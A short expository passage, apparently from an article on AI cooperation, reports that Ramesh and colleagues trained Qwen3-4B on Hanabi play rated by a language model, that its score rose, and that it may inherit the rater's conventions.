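Some reinforcement learning leaves the choice of conventions less open. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 samples of Hanabi play with ratings for the possible moves. With the longer prompt, its average score rose by 7.5 points, or 156%. The ratings came from a language model, so the training rewarded moves that this model rated highly as well as moves that led to points. The trained model may therefore pick up the conventions reflected in the ratings, whether these are human or peculiar to the rating model.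 Ramesh and colleagues did not test the trained model with people.
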